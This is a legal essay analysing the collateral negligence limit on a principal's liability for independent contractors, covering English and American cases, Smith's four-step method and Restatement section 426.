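A 2020 edition of the textbook *Construction Law* still cites the judgment Wills gave in the Queen's Bench Division, noting that the Court of Appeal reversed the decision "on other grounds". But Wills had decided the case on the basis that the negligence was collateral, and the Court of Appeal held that it was not.

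The definition is arguably useful in one direction only. A fault that remains in the structure the principal ordered may be good evidence that the negligence was not collateral. Such a fault is hard to describe as a passing incident of the work, since the principal paid for the structure and will normally keep it. But the absence of a lasting fault proves little, because a job can be most dangerous while it is still going on.

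### Harm that results directly from the authorised work

American courts have mostly followed a definition from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Robbins v. Chicago City* (decided on 18 February 1867 but dated 1866 by lawyers, after the court's term). Under it, the principal is liable for an obstruction that "results directly" from the authorised acts, but not for one that is "purely collateral" and entirely the contractor's wrong.

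Robbins was building a storehouse in Chicago with an open space below sidewalk level for light and air. The opening was about five feet wide and seven or eight feet deep, and ran 150 feet along the building. An iron grating was meant to go over it, but in the meantime it sometimes had joists across it and sometimes nothing. A city official warned Robbins that somebody would break a neck or a leg there on a sleety day, and Robbins replied that this was the contractor's business. On a stormy Sunday evening in December 1856, a man named Woodbury fell in. He recovered $15,000 from the city, which then sued Robbins for the money.

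The court gave two reasons for holding Robbins liable. The first was that he had been negligent himself, because he ignored repeated warnings after the contractor who made the opening had finished and gone. The second was that a principal cannot blame an independent contractor when the work, if left unguarded, necessarily creates a danger in the street. The court had already decided this second point in 1862 and said that "strictly speaking" it was not open for argument again, but restated it to remove any doubt. That restatement included a definition of collateral negligence, which the court did not need in order to decide the case. Smith traced most later American definitions to this passage.

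That may explain why the two halves of the definition fit together badly. Many accidents happen because a contractor does an authorised job in a wrongful way. Robbins had ordered the opening, and his lawyers argued that he had never directed anyone to leave it uncovered on that Sunday night. Woodbury's fall could reasonably be called either a direct result of the authorised opening or entirely the result of a wrongful failure to cover it, and the definition does not provide for an accident that is both.

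Later courts often replaced "directly" with "necessarily", which made the test worse. Smith objected that no careless act is strictly necessary to any job. In a 1914 federal case about loading dynamite, nobody disputed that the work could be done with perfect safety if the workers took enough care. If a principal is liable only for harm that the work makes inevitable, the contractor's negligence will always excuse the principal.

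The 1893 New York case *Ketcham v. Cohn* shows what literal necessity would cover. The contractor's workers trespassed and damaged the plaintiffs' property, but there was no proof that the contractor had worked without skill and diligence. The court concluded that the trespass was the necessary effect of the contract, so the people who had hired him could not avoid liability. The result was sensible, but it did not depend on anyone's carelessness. If a test of literal necessity works only in cases without negligence, it cannot distinguish collateral negligence from other negligence.

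Courts once had the same trouble with employees. Employers used to argue that they were liable only for acts they had commanded, and Smith observed that an employer could usually prove he had never commanded his coachman to run over the plaintiff. Courts stopped accepting that argument for employees. An Illinois court rejected a similar one in *Metropolitan West Side Elevated Railroad v Dick* (1900), pointing out that nobody authorises negligence, so a rule requiring authorisation would defeat every claim.

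The strongest defence of the *Robbins* definition applies "necessarily" to the danger instead of the carelessness. The contractor could have covered the opening in the sidewalk, but he could not do the job without making one, and an uncovered opening in a sidewalk will injure people. In 1890 the Ohio Supreme Court put the point more usefully by asking whether a principal might have anticipated the injury as a direct or probable consequence of the work if someone failed to take reasonable care.

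For the lamp, though, this only shifts the uncertainty to how the risk is described. Soldering beside a pavement necessarily brings hot metal close to passers-by, but it can be done without a defective valve. The company authorised the soldering but presumably would have objected to the valve.

### Why the answers differ

Lindley's definition lacked a way to settle the duty before considering the accident. The contrast in *Padbury v Holliday and Greenwood Ltd* between the nature of the work and its performance comes closest to supplying one, because a court can consider the nature of the work without knowing about the accident. In *Holliday v National Telephone Co*, the danger of molten metal on a highway supports the injured passer-by's claim.

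But the valve was part of the performance, since a lamp in good order would not have exploded. A court can use the contrast to decide whether to impose a duty, but not to decide which careless acts fall within it. The contrast is also less sharp than it sounds, since, as Smith pointed out, a job may be dangerous because routine carelessness is likely. Carrying loads over a crowded street is dangerous only because someone may drop one, and people who order such work know this.

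The table applies each definition to the lamp. Romer's and Cockburn's versions of the foresight test have separate rows because they lead to different results.

| Negligence is collateral if it is... | Was the lamp collateral? | What the answer depends on |
|---|---|---|
| outside the principal's duty (Lindley) | No clear answer | How widely the court states the company's duty to passers-by |
| outside the work contracted for (Rigby) | No clear answer, but probably not | Whether "the work" means soldering in the street or only joining wires |
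| impossible to guard against beforehand (Romer) | No | A barrier would have protected the passer-by |
| something the principal had no reason to anticipate (Cockburn) | No clear answer | Whether the company had to expect this fault or only an accident of this general kind |
| an incident that leaves no trace on the finished work (Wills) | Yes | The explosion did not affect the joints |
| not a direct result of the authorised acts (U.S. Supreme Court) | No clear answer | Whether the harm came from the soldering or from the faulty valve |
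| a matter of performance and not of the work's nature (*Padbury*) | No clear answer | Whether the danger was the molten metal or the faulty valve |

Only Romer and Wills give a definite answer, and they contradict each other. Romer's wording makes the company liable because it would make a principal liable for almost anything. Wills's wording excuses the company, but on a ground that would also have excused the council in *Hardaker*.

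The other definitions are uncertain because none specifies whether a court should consider the whole operation in the street or only the workman's last mistake. A court can read Lindley's "duty", Rigby's "work" and the acts a principal "authorised" broadly to fit the first view or narrowly to fit the second.

This also explains why judges rarely treat the definitions as competing. Lindley and Rigby used different wording in the same case and reached the same result. In *Wright v Tudor City Twelfth Unit* (1938), a New York case about a contractor who cleaned rubber mats with soap and water on a street, Judge Finch combined several of the definitions in one sentence. He said an owner is not liable for negligence that is collateral to the work and not reasonably to be expected, but is liable where the nature of the work makes danger readily foreseeable.

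These judges all tried to separate the dangers a principal creates by ordering a job from the mistakes that people happen to make while doing it. Their definitions are useful once a court has decided how broadly to describe the job. To make that decision on principle, the court has to ask whether the plaintiff's injury came from the risk that justifies the duty.

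## Why does the same slip count in one case and not in another?

A court that matches the injury to the risk behind the duty can reach opposite results for almost identical acts. In *Smith v. Lucky Stores*, a sign company was taking down the letters of an old shop name, each about six feet high and weighing 50 to 60 pounds. Its workers lowered the letter R to the sidewalk by crane, and one dragged it to the truck and leaned it there. He let go for a moment to reach for some wire, and a gust blew the letter onto a woman walking past. Nobody disputed that the store would have been liable if the letter had hit her while it was being lowered. But it had already reached the ground, so the California Court of Appeal held that the store was not liable.

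The judges relied on two American textbooks. Harper and James wrote that, where the duty exists because the work is dangerous, carelessness is collateral if it "does not involve the risks that made the work peculiarly dangerous". Prosser similarly defined collateral carelessness as carelessness unconnected with any special risk that one would expect the work to create. Both definitions specify what the carelessness is collateral to, which Smith found missing from the word "collateral" itself.

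On this approach, the store's duty came from the danger of moving heavy letters above people's heads. A letter leaning against a truck is about as dangerous as any other object of that size leaning there. The trial judge compared it to a sheet of metal that a parcel driver props against his van outside a shop. The plaintiff's lawyer called the comparison "not apt", but the appeal court thought it was fair.

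No act is therefore collateral in itself. Smith made this point in 1941 by comparing real cases, usually as if they all involved the same contractor.

### The painter

Smith imagined a business owner who hires a painter to repaint the whole premises, including an upstairs storeroom and a sign that hangs over the sidewalk. The painter has an accident with his bucket in each place. In the real cases the example is based on, the principal was liable for the accident at the sign but not for the one in the storeroom.

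In *Drennen Co. v. Jordan* (1913), Justice Sayre described the indoor accident for the Alabama Supreme Court. A workman was coating the upstairs walls of a Birmingham store with calcimine, a kind of whitewash. He climbed a stepladder he had not opened properly and tipped his bucket against a window. The glass broke, and some calcimine fell on a woman in the street and got into her eye. (In Smith's version, the bucket itself lands on the pedestrian.) The court held that painting inside walls from an ordinary stepladder was not dangerous to people on the sidewalk, so the store could leave the method to the contractor.

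The outdoor accident happened in Ohio. The painter sat on a swinging seat beside the sign, with his bucket hanging below him from an S-shaped hook that was open at one end. The bucket came off the hook and hit a pedestrian. In *Richman Bros. v. Miller*, Judge Matthias (1936) quoted a Tennessee judgment about an awning that fell during repairs, in which the court said that denying such work was dangerous would "assert the perfection of mankind and deny the laws of gravity". He held that the store owed the public a duty to see that someone took reasonable care for their safety while the sign was being repainted.

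Both painters were careless with a bucket, and both injured someone in the street. But painting a sign above a sidewalk necessarily puts paint over pedestrians' heads, while painting a storeroom does not. Falling paint is therefore a reason to impose a non-delegable duty for the sign work, whereas in the storeroom job it is a freak accident.

The contrast between the two cases is less clear than Smith made it look. The day before the Ohio accident, someone told the store manager that paint was falling on the sidewalk and that there were no barricades or warning signs. A store that ignores such a warning has arguably been careless itself, and could be liable even if it owed no non-delegable duty. Matthias based his decision on the duty to the public, so the case does support Smith, but the warning may well have helped the plaintiff with the jury.

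The Alabama case contains a better example of matching harm to risk, which Smith did not use. A city ordinance required builders or owners to put a temporary shed over the sidewalk when they built or improved anything above one storey. A shed would have kept the calcimine off the plaintiff, but Sayre held that the ordinance did not apply, because its purpose was to protect people from objects that the work might require builders to handle above the street. Paint that came through a window from inside was not that kind of danger.

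### The plumber

Smith's plumber is putting water pipes into an old house and harms three people. He digs a hole near the sidewalk to reach the water main and leaves it unguarded, and someone falls in. The principal was liable for this in *Olah v Katz* (1926), where the victim was a child. The plumber then tunnels carelessly under the wall shared with the house next door and damages the neighbour's property, for which the principal was liable in *Briggs v Klosse* (1892). Finally, he knocks a board off a window sill and it hits someone in the courtyard below, for which the principal was not liable.

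The board comes from *Hyman v. Barrett* (1918), a New York Court of Appeals case in which the victim was a tenant on her way home. Judge Cardozo accepted that the landlord had to use reasonable care to keep the courtyard safe. But he reasoned that installing a pipe did not in itself make the courtyard unsafe, and that the landlord had no reason to expect a workman to "throw a shelf out of the window". In his view, the landlord had no more failed in his duty than if a tenant's child had thrown the shelf.

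Smith explained the three results by dividing the job into parts. Digging beside a sidewalk and tunnelling under a shared wall are both dangerous to other people, so the principal answers for ordinary carelessness in either. Smith thought the board had nothing to do with any dangerous part of the job.

That explanation works well for the hole and the wall but less well for the board. The workmen were on a scaffold at the third floor, setting pipe above a yard that the tenants had to cross to reach their homes, which is not very different from painting a sign above a sidewalk. Smith wrongly described the plumber as working on the second floor, which makes the accident sound like the one in the storeroom. There were probably fewer people below than on a sidewalk, and the workmen did not need to move the board to fit the pipe, whereas a painter does need his paint. Those differences may justify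 the different result, but another court could easily have held that men who handle materials on a scaffold are likely to drop some of them.

A principal is not always liable for a hole that a contractor leaves. In *Weinfeld v. Kaplan* (1940), a heating contractor's workmen left a hole in the plaintiff's path. A New York court held that this was collateral negligence and found no uncommon danger in the work on the heating system. The judges evidently did not think that a heating job normally leaves a hole where people walk, whereas a plumber cannot dig down to a water main beside a sidewalk without making a hole there.

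Smith opened his article with a harder pair of cases, both about mortar. In *Strauss v City of Louisville* (1900), a workman splashed mortar from a mortar box into the plaintiff's eye, and the court called this collateral. In *Pye v Faxon* (1892), mortar from a wall under construction spattered the plaintiff's windows and the washing in her back yard, and the principal had to pay. Smith asked whether anyone could reconcile the two. The most likely answer is that people who build a wall beside a neighbour's yard will drop mortar into the yard unless they take precautions, while using a mortar box does not usually endanger anyone's eyes. But this distinction holds only if the risk in *Pye* is described as mortar falling from a wall. If it is described as wet mortar landing on nearby people or property, it would seem to cover both accidents.

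### Smith's method in four steps

Smith did not number the steps of his analysis, but a court that follows it has to answer four questions:

1. What risk made the duty non-delegable?
2. Which part of the work carries that risk?
3. Did the injury come from that risk?
4. Was the contractor doing the job in a normal way?

The negligence is collateral if the injury came from some other risk, or if the contractor used a method that nobody would have expected.

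The part of the work that carries the risk may be the finished result, a single stage, or the whole operation. A badly secured lamp above a sidewalk is a dangerous result. A temporary trench beside a road is dangerous for one stage, while it is open. A bridge over a crowded street may be dangerous throughout construction and safe afterwards. The principal is liable only for what happens in the dangerous part. In the case of the letter R, the dangerous stage ended once the crane had set the letter down.

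Smith's main example was a pile of earth that workmen leave beside a trench in a public street, which a driver then hits. He based it on the Arkansas case *Pine Bluff Natural Gas Company v. Senyard*, where the obstacle was gravel. The risk is that people using the road will run into something the work has left there, and the driver's injury clearly comes from that risk. The workmen could have carried the earth to a vacant lot, but the negligence is not collateral, because labourers normally leave earth in the nearest convenient place. A dissenting judge in *Senyard* objected that it "certainly was not necessary" to put the gravel where it would obstruct the street, but Smith thought it was enough that workmen usually would.

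In this method, "normal" work can include careless work. Smith thought a court should take account of the natural traits of workmen as a group, and he counted routine carelessness among the dangers of a job. If "normal" meant "careful", no negligent act would be normal, and the principal would never be liable.

A New York appeals court came close to that position in 2021, in a case summarised in New York Appellate Digest's *The Property Owner Was Not Liable for the Actions of the Independent Contractor*. An oil supplier had run a hose across a sidewalk for a delivery, and a pedestrian said she had tripped over it. The supplier had consistently taken safety measures on earlier deliveries, and nobody had complained. The court decided that the supplier's negligence this time was collateral and "not reasonably to be expected", so the property owner was not liable.

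This is hard to reconcile with Smith's method. Tripping is the obvious danger of a hose across a sidewalk, the supplier was using the hose in the ordinary way, and forgetting to guard it is an ordinary lapse. The supplier's good record is relevant to whether the owner was careless in trusting it, but a non-delegable duty makes a principal liable even if it was not careless. A hose across a sidewalk is also just as hazardous even though earlier pedestrians got past it safely.

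### Methods nobody expected

In *McNamee v Hunt* (1898), the principal ordered a hole and had every reason to think that the contractor would dig it. The contractor negligently blasted it out instead and injured the plaintiff. The principal was not liable. This seems clearly right, because a person who orders a hole can expect that someone might fall into it, but not that a contractor who was expected to dig will use explosives.

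*Davis v Whiting* (1909) is a closer case. An owner wanted the shutters on a building painted, and painters had always done this with the shutters in place. This painter took them all down first, and one fell five storeys and hit a pedestrian. The court treated the negligence as collateral. Smith called this and the other decisions about unusual methods "manifestly sound", but the pedestrian had a reasonable argument. A painter working on shutters five storeys above a street may drop a brush or a bucket on someone, so the owner arguably had a duty to protect people below from falling objects whichever method the painter used. A barrier on the sidewalk would have kept pedestrians away from the shutter as well as the brush. The owner's answer is that a falling shutter is much more dangerous, and that he had ordered nothing that required moving one. The finding of collateral negligence depends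 entirely on the unusual method, because the injury looks very much like the kind to expect from painting shutters at that height.

Smith's last example was an 1899 Ohio case in which a contractor used a rope to pull down a brick wall left standing after a fire. The plaintiff was injured, and the owner was held liable. Scaffolds and nets would have made the job safe, but at enormous cost, so pulling the wall down was a normal method. Smith then supposed that the wall came down safely but that a badly braced derrick overturned and hurt someone. He thought the owner should not be liable in that case, because the wall was the danger that justified the duty.

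The nearest real case he found was *James Griffith & Sons v Williams* (1912), also from Ohio. The principal won because the fire had left the wall in a safe condition, so taking it down was not dangerous work. But the court added that even if the wall had been "manifestly dangerous", the principal would have been liable only for damage resulting from the wall's defective condition.

That remark states the collateral negligence limit better than most of Smith's paired cases. In *Drennen* the court found no dangerous work, so the store owed no non-delegable duty for the limit to restrict, and the court could decide the case on the general rule alone. The Ohio court supposed that there was such a duty and still said that some injuries would fall outside it. But it did not have to decide the point, and the remark is not obviously correct. Demolishing a high wall often involves heavy machinery,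 and a machine that topples over threatens the same neighbours and passers-by as the wall does. The derrick is therefore a separate risk only if the danger is defined as the wall collapsing, rather than as something heavy falling on people near the demolition.

### How broadly should a court describe the risk?

Smith's method depends on how the risk is described, and lawyers for each side will offer the description that suits their client. The owner of a sign in Akron tried this in the Ohio Court of Appeals (1933). A contractor's men had leaned a ladder against the sign to repair it, and the ladder fell and injured someone. The owner argued that he was not liable because the sign had not fallen. Three years later, in *Richman*, the Ohio Supreme Court held the store liable for the bucket, although the sign had not fallen there either. The court was concerned with the danger to people below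 during the work, which is a broader risk than the collapse of the sign.

California courts have preferred narrower descriptions. In *Schmidlin v. Alta Planing Mill Co.*, painters were using an empty scaffold to hoist a bucket to the top of a building when it fell and hit the plaintiff. The California Supreme Court was willing to assume that the painting was inherently dangerous, but still held that the principal was not liable because the way the men raised the bucket "formed no attribute, part, or characteristic of the work itself". The California Court of Appeal cited this with approval in the case about the letter R. But painting the top of a building requires raising paint to it, and it is difficult to see why a bucket being raised should be a different risk from a bucket hanging beside a sign.

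The same difficulty arises with employees. Smith compared collateral negligence with cases about railroad torpedoes, small explosive charges that make a warning noise when a train runs over them. Some courts held a railroad liable when an employee misused a torpedo as a practical joke, because people are tempted to play jokes with them. But in a 1913 Iowa case, an employee used a torpedo as a weight to throw a love letter to a young woman who lived beside the track. The torpedo later ended up in a kitchen stove and injured the plaintiff, and the railroad was not liable. Smith thought the results consistent. They are if the relevant risk is horseplay, but if it is that a stray torpedo will explode near someone, the employee's reason for throwing it should not have mattered.

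In *Padbury v Holliday and Greenwood Ltd*, a tool blew off a window sill. The tool is an example of the risk if a court describes that risk broadly, as "an object may fall into the street", but only a detail of how somebody did the work if the court describes it more narrowly, as "a window may fall while the men are fitting it". A description as broad as "someone may get hurt" would abolish the limit, and one as narrow as "a fitter may leave this tool on this sill" would abolish the duty. A court has to choose something in between, for a reason that does not depend on which side it wants to win.

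One possible reason comes from *Jager v. Adams*, a Massachusetts case about a brick that fell from a wall under construction. The court said that bricks may fall even when the bricklayers take ordinary care, and that the builder may therefore have to put up barriers. If careful workmen sometimes drop things, falling objects must be a risk of the work and not just of bad workmanship. This reasoning is more useful for showing that a risk belongs to a job than for showing that it does not, since a careful painter would have used a closed hook and the bucket in *Richman* would probably have stayed where it was.

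The Alabama court's treatment of the ordinance is a better guide. The court considered what the precaution was for, and concluded that the city wanted to protect people from things that builders had to handle above the street for the work. In *Padbury*, that would include the tool, because fitters need tools at the window and have to put them down somewhere. It would exclude a lunch box a fitter had left on the sill, and the paint that came out of the storeroom in *Drennen*.

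If the main contractors in *Padbury* owed a non-delegable duty to people in the street, it is hard to justify applying that duty to windows but not to the tools for fitting them. The decision is easier to defend on the other available ground, that fitting windows was not dangerous enough to create such a duty.

### A stone in 1849 and a hammer in 1905

Two accidents at railway bridges had very similar facts but opposite outcomes. In *Reedie v London and North Western Railway* (1849), a workman dropped a stone from a bridge that a contractor was building over a highway, and the railway company was not liable. In September 1905, a hammer fell from a bridge that contractors were building over Stokes Street in Havre de Grace, Maryland. It broke the umbrella of a woman walking underneath, who wrenched herself away and suffered serious internal injuries. In *Philadelphia, Baltimore & Washington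 Railroad v. Mitchell* (1908), Judge Schmucker upheld the jury's verdict against the railroad.

Location can hardly explain the different results, since both bridges crossed public roads. It helped the Maryland plaintiff because the court held that a principal cannot use a contractor to escape the duty not to interfere with the public's safe use of the street. But that argument applied equally to the stone in *Reedie*, and Charlesworth, an English writer on negligence, questioned the decision for this reason in the 1930s.

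The date explains much more, because in 1849 the judges had not yet decided *Ellis*, *Hole* or *Bower v Peate*, so the English law of non-delegable duties had barely begun. According to Smith, *Reedie* disposed of an older exception under which people who had work done on their land might be liable for their contractors. The court was applying the general rule and did not have to consider whether a falling stone lay within the risk behind a non-delegable duty. Later lawyers who cited the case as an example of collateral negligence gave it a meaning it could not have had at the time.

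The date explains only part of the difference. As late as 1936, New York's highest court listed the dropped stone among the things for which a principal is not liable, in the same passage where it said that a principal is liable for an excavation. By then it already had many non-delegable duties to draw on. It treated "dropping a stone" as a kind of act, without asking what work the man was doing or how often people who do that work drop things.

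The Maryland jury heard evidence on that subject. Riveters had to fix each rivet while it was red or white hot, so they worked fast, and rivets and tools frequently fell to the ground. Some witnesses said that objects had often fallen from this bridge and that nobody had kept the public away. Others said that the contractors had posted watchmen and closed off the part of the street below the work. The railroad also produced evidence that the men had finished riveting above the plaintiff's side of the street before the accident. The court left the jury to decide, as a question of fact, whether the railroad should have anticipated such an injury as a probable consequence of the work.

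The court in Schmucker said little about the meaning of "collateral" and more about whether the plaintiff could recover for an injury caused partly by fright. The case is valuable for its evidence. Before the hammer fell, anyone who had watched the riveters for a few days could have described the risk as tools and rivets falling into the street, so the plaintiff's lawyers did not have to invent a description to fit the accident. Smith's example of protecting the public was roofing over the highway, which he admitted would be extremely costly. The evidence about watchmen and barricades suggests that the railroad could have insisted on much cheaper precautions.

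So the date accounts for most of the difference between the stone and the hammer, and the description of the risk accounts for the rest. A plaintiff like the one in *Padbury* would now want to call witnesses about how often window fitters leave tools on sills and how often the tools fall off. New York courts have sometimes left such questions for trial. *Question of Fact Whether a Building Manager Owed a Duty to Plaintiff* (New York Appellate Digest, 2015) reports a case in which a contractor's window-washing equipment struck a pedestrian on the sidewalk. The appeal court would not decide without a trial whether the work was inherently dangerous.

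## How do American courts apply the rule under the Restatement?

The version of the limit that American judges now quote is section 426 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, which the American Law Institute published in 1965. It concerns physical harm, and it protects only a principal who has not been negligent too. Such a principal is not liable for a contractor's negligence if three conditions hold:

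- The negligence "consists solely in the improper manner in which he does the work".
- It creates a risk that is "not inherent in or normal to the work".
- The principal "had no reason to contemplate the contractor's negligence" when making the contract.

The word "and" joins the conditions, so a principal must meet all three to be protected. In *Jones v. Washington Suburban Sanitary Commission*, Judge Salmon (2019) gave an example much like the old case of the falling shutter. An owner hires a contractor to paint some windows in place, but the contractor takes them out first and drops one five floors. His only fault is in how he did the job. Painting windows in place does not normally cause them to fall, and the owner had no reason to expect that it would. All three conditions are met, so the owner is not liable.

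The owner could not rely on section 426 if any one of these conditions failed, even if the other two still held. If the contractor had mentioned, before the owner signed, that he always took windows out by hand and never used a rope, the owner would have had reason to expect the carelessness. If the owner had ordered new windows, somebody would have had to take out the old ones, so dropping one would be a normal risk of the work. If the painter had put a window back so loosely that it fell out a month later, his negligence would no longer lie solely in his way of working, because he would also have left the building with a defect.

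To hold the owner liable, the plaintiff would still have to show that the owner owed a non-delegable duty, usually under a neighbouring section of the Restatement.

Because of its words about the principal's own negligence, section 426 would not defeat a claim that the principal kept control over part of the job and used it carelessly. In *Gonzalez v. Mathis*, Justice Groban listed this careless use of control as one of two limited circumstances in which a hirer in California may be liable to a contractor's injured worker, provided that the carelessness contributed to the injury.

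### How does section 426 fit with sections 416 and 427?

Section 416 covers work that the principal should recognise as likely to create a peculiar risk unless someone takes special precautions. The principal is liable if the contractor does not take reasonable care over those precautions, even if the contract required them. The California Supreme Court explained in *Toland* that the risk need only be likely, not certain, to arise from the usual method of doing the work, or from a particular method that the principal knows the contractor will use.

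In a comment on section 416, the Institute compared two trucking jobs. A principal who hires a trucker to carry ordinary goods is not liable if the trucker fails to inspect the brakes or drives too fast, because these risks call only for ordinary precautions. But a principal who hires a trucker to carry giant logs weighing several tons is liable if the trucker does not anchor them properly. Section 416 therefore limits the duty by its own terms, and speeding with a load of logs falls outside it even without section 426.

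Section 427 overlaps with section 416. It makes the principal liable if the contractor fails to take reasonable precautions against a special danger that is inherent in or normal to the work, or that the principal has reason to contemplate when making the contract. Two of the conditions in section 426 are almost the exact reverse, because negligence is collateral only if the danger is neither normal to the work nor one the principal had reason to expect. A plaintiff who has proved a claim under section 427 has therefore usually defeated the collateral negligence limit as well.

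One difference in wording could mislead a principal, because section 427 is about expecting the danger and section 426 is about expecting the negligence. A shopkeeper who hires a roofer with a spotless record has no particular reason to expect the roofer to forget the barrier. But falling slates are a normal risk of roofing above a busy pavement, so the shopkeeper still fails one of the three conditions and is liable. The property owner in the 2021 New York case about the oil hose, who won partly because the supplier had always been careful before, would have had the same difficulty under section 426.

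Section 426 matters more when the principal's duty does not depend on the work being dangerous. Under section 422, for example, a person in possession of land who has building work done there is liable for harm from the unsafe condition of the structure, as if that person had done the work. Section 422 does not limit this duty to special dangers, and almost any careless act by a builder might make a building unsafe for a few minutes.

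### The letter on the sidewalk

The California Court of Appeal quoted section 426 in a footnote in *Smith v. Lucky Stores* (1976), where the gust of wind blew the letter R onto a passer-by. The judges did not go through the three conditions. They called the accident "a textbook example" of collateral negligence and concentrated on the kind of risk.

Two workmen were removing a sign that spelled "Ardens". They parked a truck with a crane at the curb and set up a 28-foot metal ladder across the sidewalk, with a small wooden stepladder underneath to warn pedestrians, but they put up no signs, ropes or barricades. They had loaded the A, and the R was standing against the truck, when the plaintiff, who was about 79, walked past. She settled with the sign company for $6,866, so the appeal decided whether she could recover anything more for what the court described as serious injuries.

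Two of the conditions are easy to apply. The workman's fault was in how he handled the letter, since he let go of it for a moment, and nothing suggests that the store had reason to expect this. The case therefore depends on whether a toppling letter was a normal risk of taking down the sign.

The store would have been liable for a letter that fell on its way down, but the trial judge thought this liability ended once the letter reached the pavement. He compared the letter to a parcel driver's sheet of metal, and thought no one would hold a shop liable if the wind flipped the sheet onto a pedestrian.

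The comment about the two trucks gives the court some support. Lowering a 60-pound letter over a sidewalk by crane calls for special precautions, and the people who order the work should know that. Once the letter is on the ground, someone only has to keep hold of it, which looks more like an ordinary precaution, such as checking a truck's brakes, than a special one, such as anchoring a load of logs.

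But the comparison with the parcel driver assumes the point in dispute. A shop that sends out a parcel has not ordered dangerous work, so it has no non-delegable duty for the limit to restrict. The store had ordered dangerous work, and the question was how much of the job involved that danger. Each of the sign's six letters had to cross the sidewalk at ground level to get from the crane to the truck. So a tall, flat letter standing among pedestrians was as regular a part of the job as one hanging from a cable.

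The missing barricades also help the plaintiff. Roping off the whole area was the obvious precaution against the hanging letters, and the rope would have kept her away from the R, since the men could hardly have taken it down and put it back up between letters. This does not settle the matter, because a shed over the sidewalk would have kept the calcimine off the plaintiff in *Drennen Co. v. Jordan*, and the store still won. But the calcimine in *Drennen* came from an indoor job that had nothing to do with the street, while the men here had just lowered the R over the sidewalk and had not finished moving it.

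The line at the pavement is clear and easy to apply, but it is not a very convincing reason for the decision, since six-foot letters are still dangerous on the ground. The argument about ordinary precautions is better, though it depends on evidence. If sign crews normally strap letters to the truck or have a second man hold them on windy days, the precaution starts to look special, and the store should probably have lost.

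### Operative details and faulty equipment

California judges have two other ways of describing collateral negligence. In *Toland*, the California Supreme Court treated a contractor's carelessness as collateral if it concerns an "operative detail of the work" rather than the overall plan. Taken alone, this test would excuse too much. The way a worker hooks a letter to a crane is an operative detail, yet everyone in *Smith v. Lucky Stores* accepted that the store would have been liable if a letter had fallen on the way down.

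The Institute's comment on section 426 uses the same phrase, but with qualifications that the shorter version omits. It refers to details that one can ordinarily expect a contractor to carry out with proper care. Even then, the principal may be liable for negligence in them if the circumstances give warning of a special reason to take precautions or a special risk in the work. With these qualifications, the phrase is close to the rest of section 426.

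Many decisions about collateral negligence actually rest on the ground that the principal owed no special duty. *Schmidlin v. Alta Planing Mill Co.*, in which a bucket fell while painters were hoisting it, is more useful because the plaintiff lost even assuming the work was dangerous enough to create such a duty. The trial judge had ended the case with a nonsuit, meaning he thought the plaintiff's evidence could not support a verdict.

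The California Court of Appeal described the limit differently in *Holman v. State of California* (1975), which it later quoted in the case about the letters. *Holman* required a "direct causal relationship" between the peculiar risk and the plaintiff's injuries. The principal is not liable for an injury caused by a separate risk, and the court gave the example of faulty equipment supplied by the contractor. On that reasoning, the telephone company in *Holliday v National Telephone Company* would have had a strong defence, because the lamp with the faulty valve was part of the contractor's equipment.

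The *Holman* example seems too broad as a general rule. A worn cable on a crane is a defect in the contractor's equipment, but if it snaps and drops a sign letter on a pedestrian, the injury comes from the danger that justified the duty. It makes more sense to read *Holman* as being about equipment whose failure would be just as dangerous on any other job, such as the brakes on the contractor's truck. Even that defence would fail under section 426 if the principal knew about the bad brakes when it signed the contract, because it would have had reason to expect the negligence.

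### A drop cloth and a set of bleachers

The New Mexico Court of Appeals has applied section 426 to owners who must keep their premises safe for visitors. A woman leaving work in a commercial building tripped over a drop cloth that a painter's employee had left in a vestibule just outside her employer's door. The building's owner had hired the painter to paint the exterior. The trial judge dismissed the woman's claim against the owner because the painter was an independent contractor.

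In *Broome v. Byrd*, Judge Apodaca (1991) reversed that decision. He held that the owner of a commercial building can be liable for a contractor's negligence in areas the owner still controls. The owner makes money by keeping the building open during the work, can insure against accidents, and can choose a solvent contractor and insist on safety procedures. The judge saw no principled reason for the owner to escape liability just because the owner had hired a painter instead of using his own staff.

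The owner then argued that the negligence was collateral. Apodaca sent the case back for trial, saying it was a question of fact whether placing the cloth was a normal risk that the owner should have contemplated. This seems right, because each side had a reasonable argument. Painters use drop cloths on almost every job, and a cloth on a floor where people walk is an obvious thing to trip over. But the job was to paint the outside of the building, and an owner might not expect to find a cloth in an indoor vestibule.

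Four years later the same judge reached a firmer conclusion in a case about metal bleachers. A restaurant had hired a contractor to extend its premises, and he put up the bleachers so that customers could watch a large television. They collapsed after about four months and injured a customer. The restaurant admitted that the contractor had assembled them negligently, but argued that a jury should decide whether this was an unusual kind of negligence that nobody could have anticipated.

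Apodaca (1995), in *Otero v. Jordon Restaurant Enterprises*, held that whether the negligence was collateral was not a question for the jury. He called the limit "an exception to an exception" and confined it to negligence that makes a place temporarily unsafe while work is in progress. Negligence that leaves a defect in the finished structure is not collateral. The restaurant had to ensure that its premises were reasonably safe, and the contractor had handed over premises that were not. The jury's $47,000 verdict against both stood.

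The decision in *Otero* fits the text of section 426. The restaurant could not show that the contractor's negligence consisted "solely" in the improper manner of the work, because the contractor had left a defective structure. It therefore did not matter how surprising the mistake was. Apodaca cited Smith's 1941 article for the distinction between the way a contractor works and the result. The rule in *Otero* also keeps the useful half of Justice Wills's idea about incidents that leave no trace, which is that negligence is not collateral if it leaves a lasting defect. The other half would make negligence collateral whenever the hazard was temporary, and the court in *Broome* avoided it by leaving a temporary hazard to the jury.

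*Otero* favors plaintiffs more than its facts required. Seating collapsing under customers is plainly among the risks that justify a duty to keep a restaurant safe, and the court could have said so without adopting a rule for all finished structures. But the rule is easy to apply, because a court can usually tell whether the work was finished and does not have to guess what a restaurant owner should have foreseen.

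### A manhole and an oversized shed

Two more recent cases concern danger to people on a road. In May 2013, a subcontractor was going to photograph sewers for the Washington Suburban Sanitary Commission. Two of its workers ran into a Maryland street while the traffic light was red, lifted a manhole cover, and ran back to the sidewalk when the light turned green, leaving the cover badly seated. A car drove over it and lost its driveshaft and a rear tyre, and the driver hit his face on the steering wheel.

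The Commission called the job a "routine inspection" and the mistake collateral to it. Salmon disagreed, because inspecting the sewer required taking covers off manholes in a public street, and a jury could find it foreseeable that doing this without signs or barriers would endanger cars. The opinion is unreported, so Maryland lawyers may not cite it as authority, but it is a good example of negligence that lay solely in how the work was done and was still not collateral. The men had replaced the cover carelessly, and a badly closed manhole is the normal risk of opening one.

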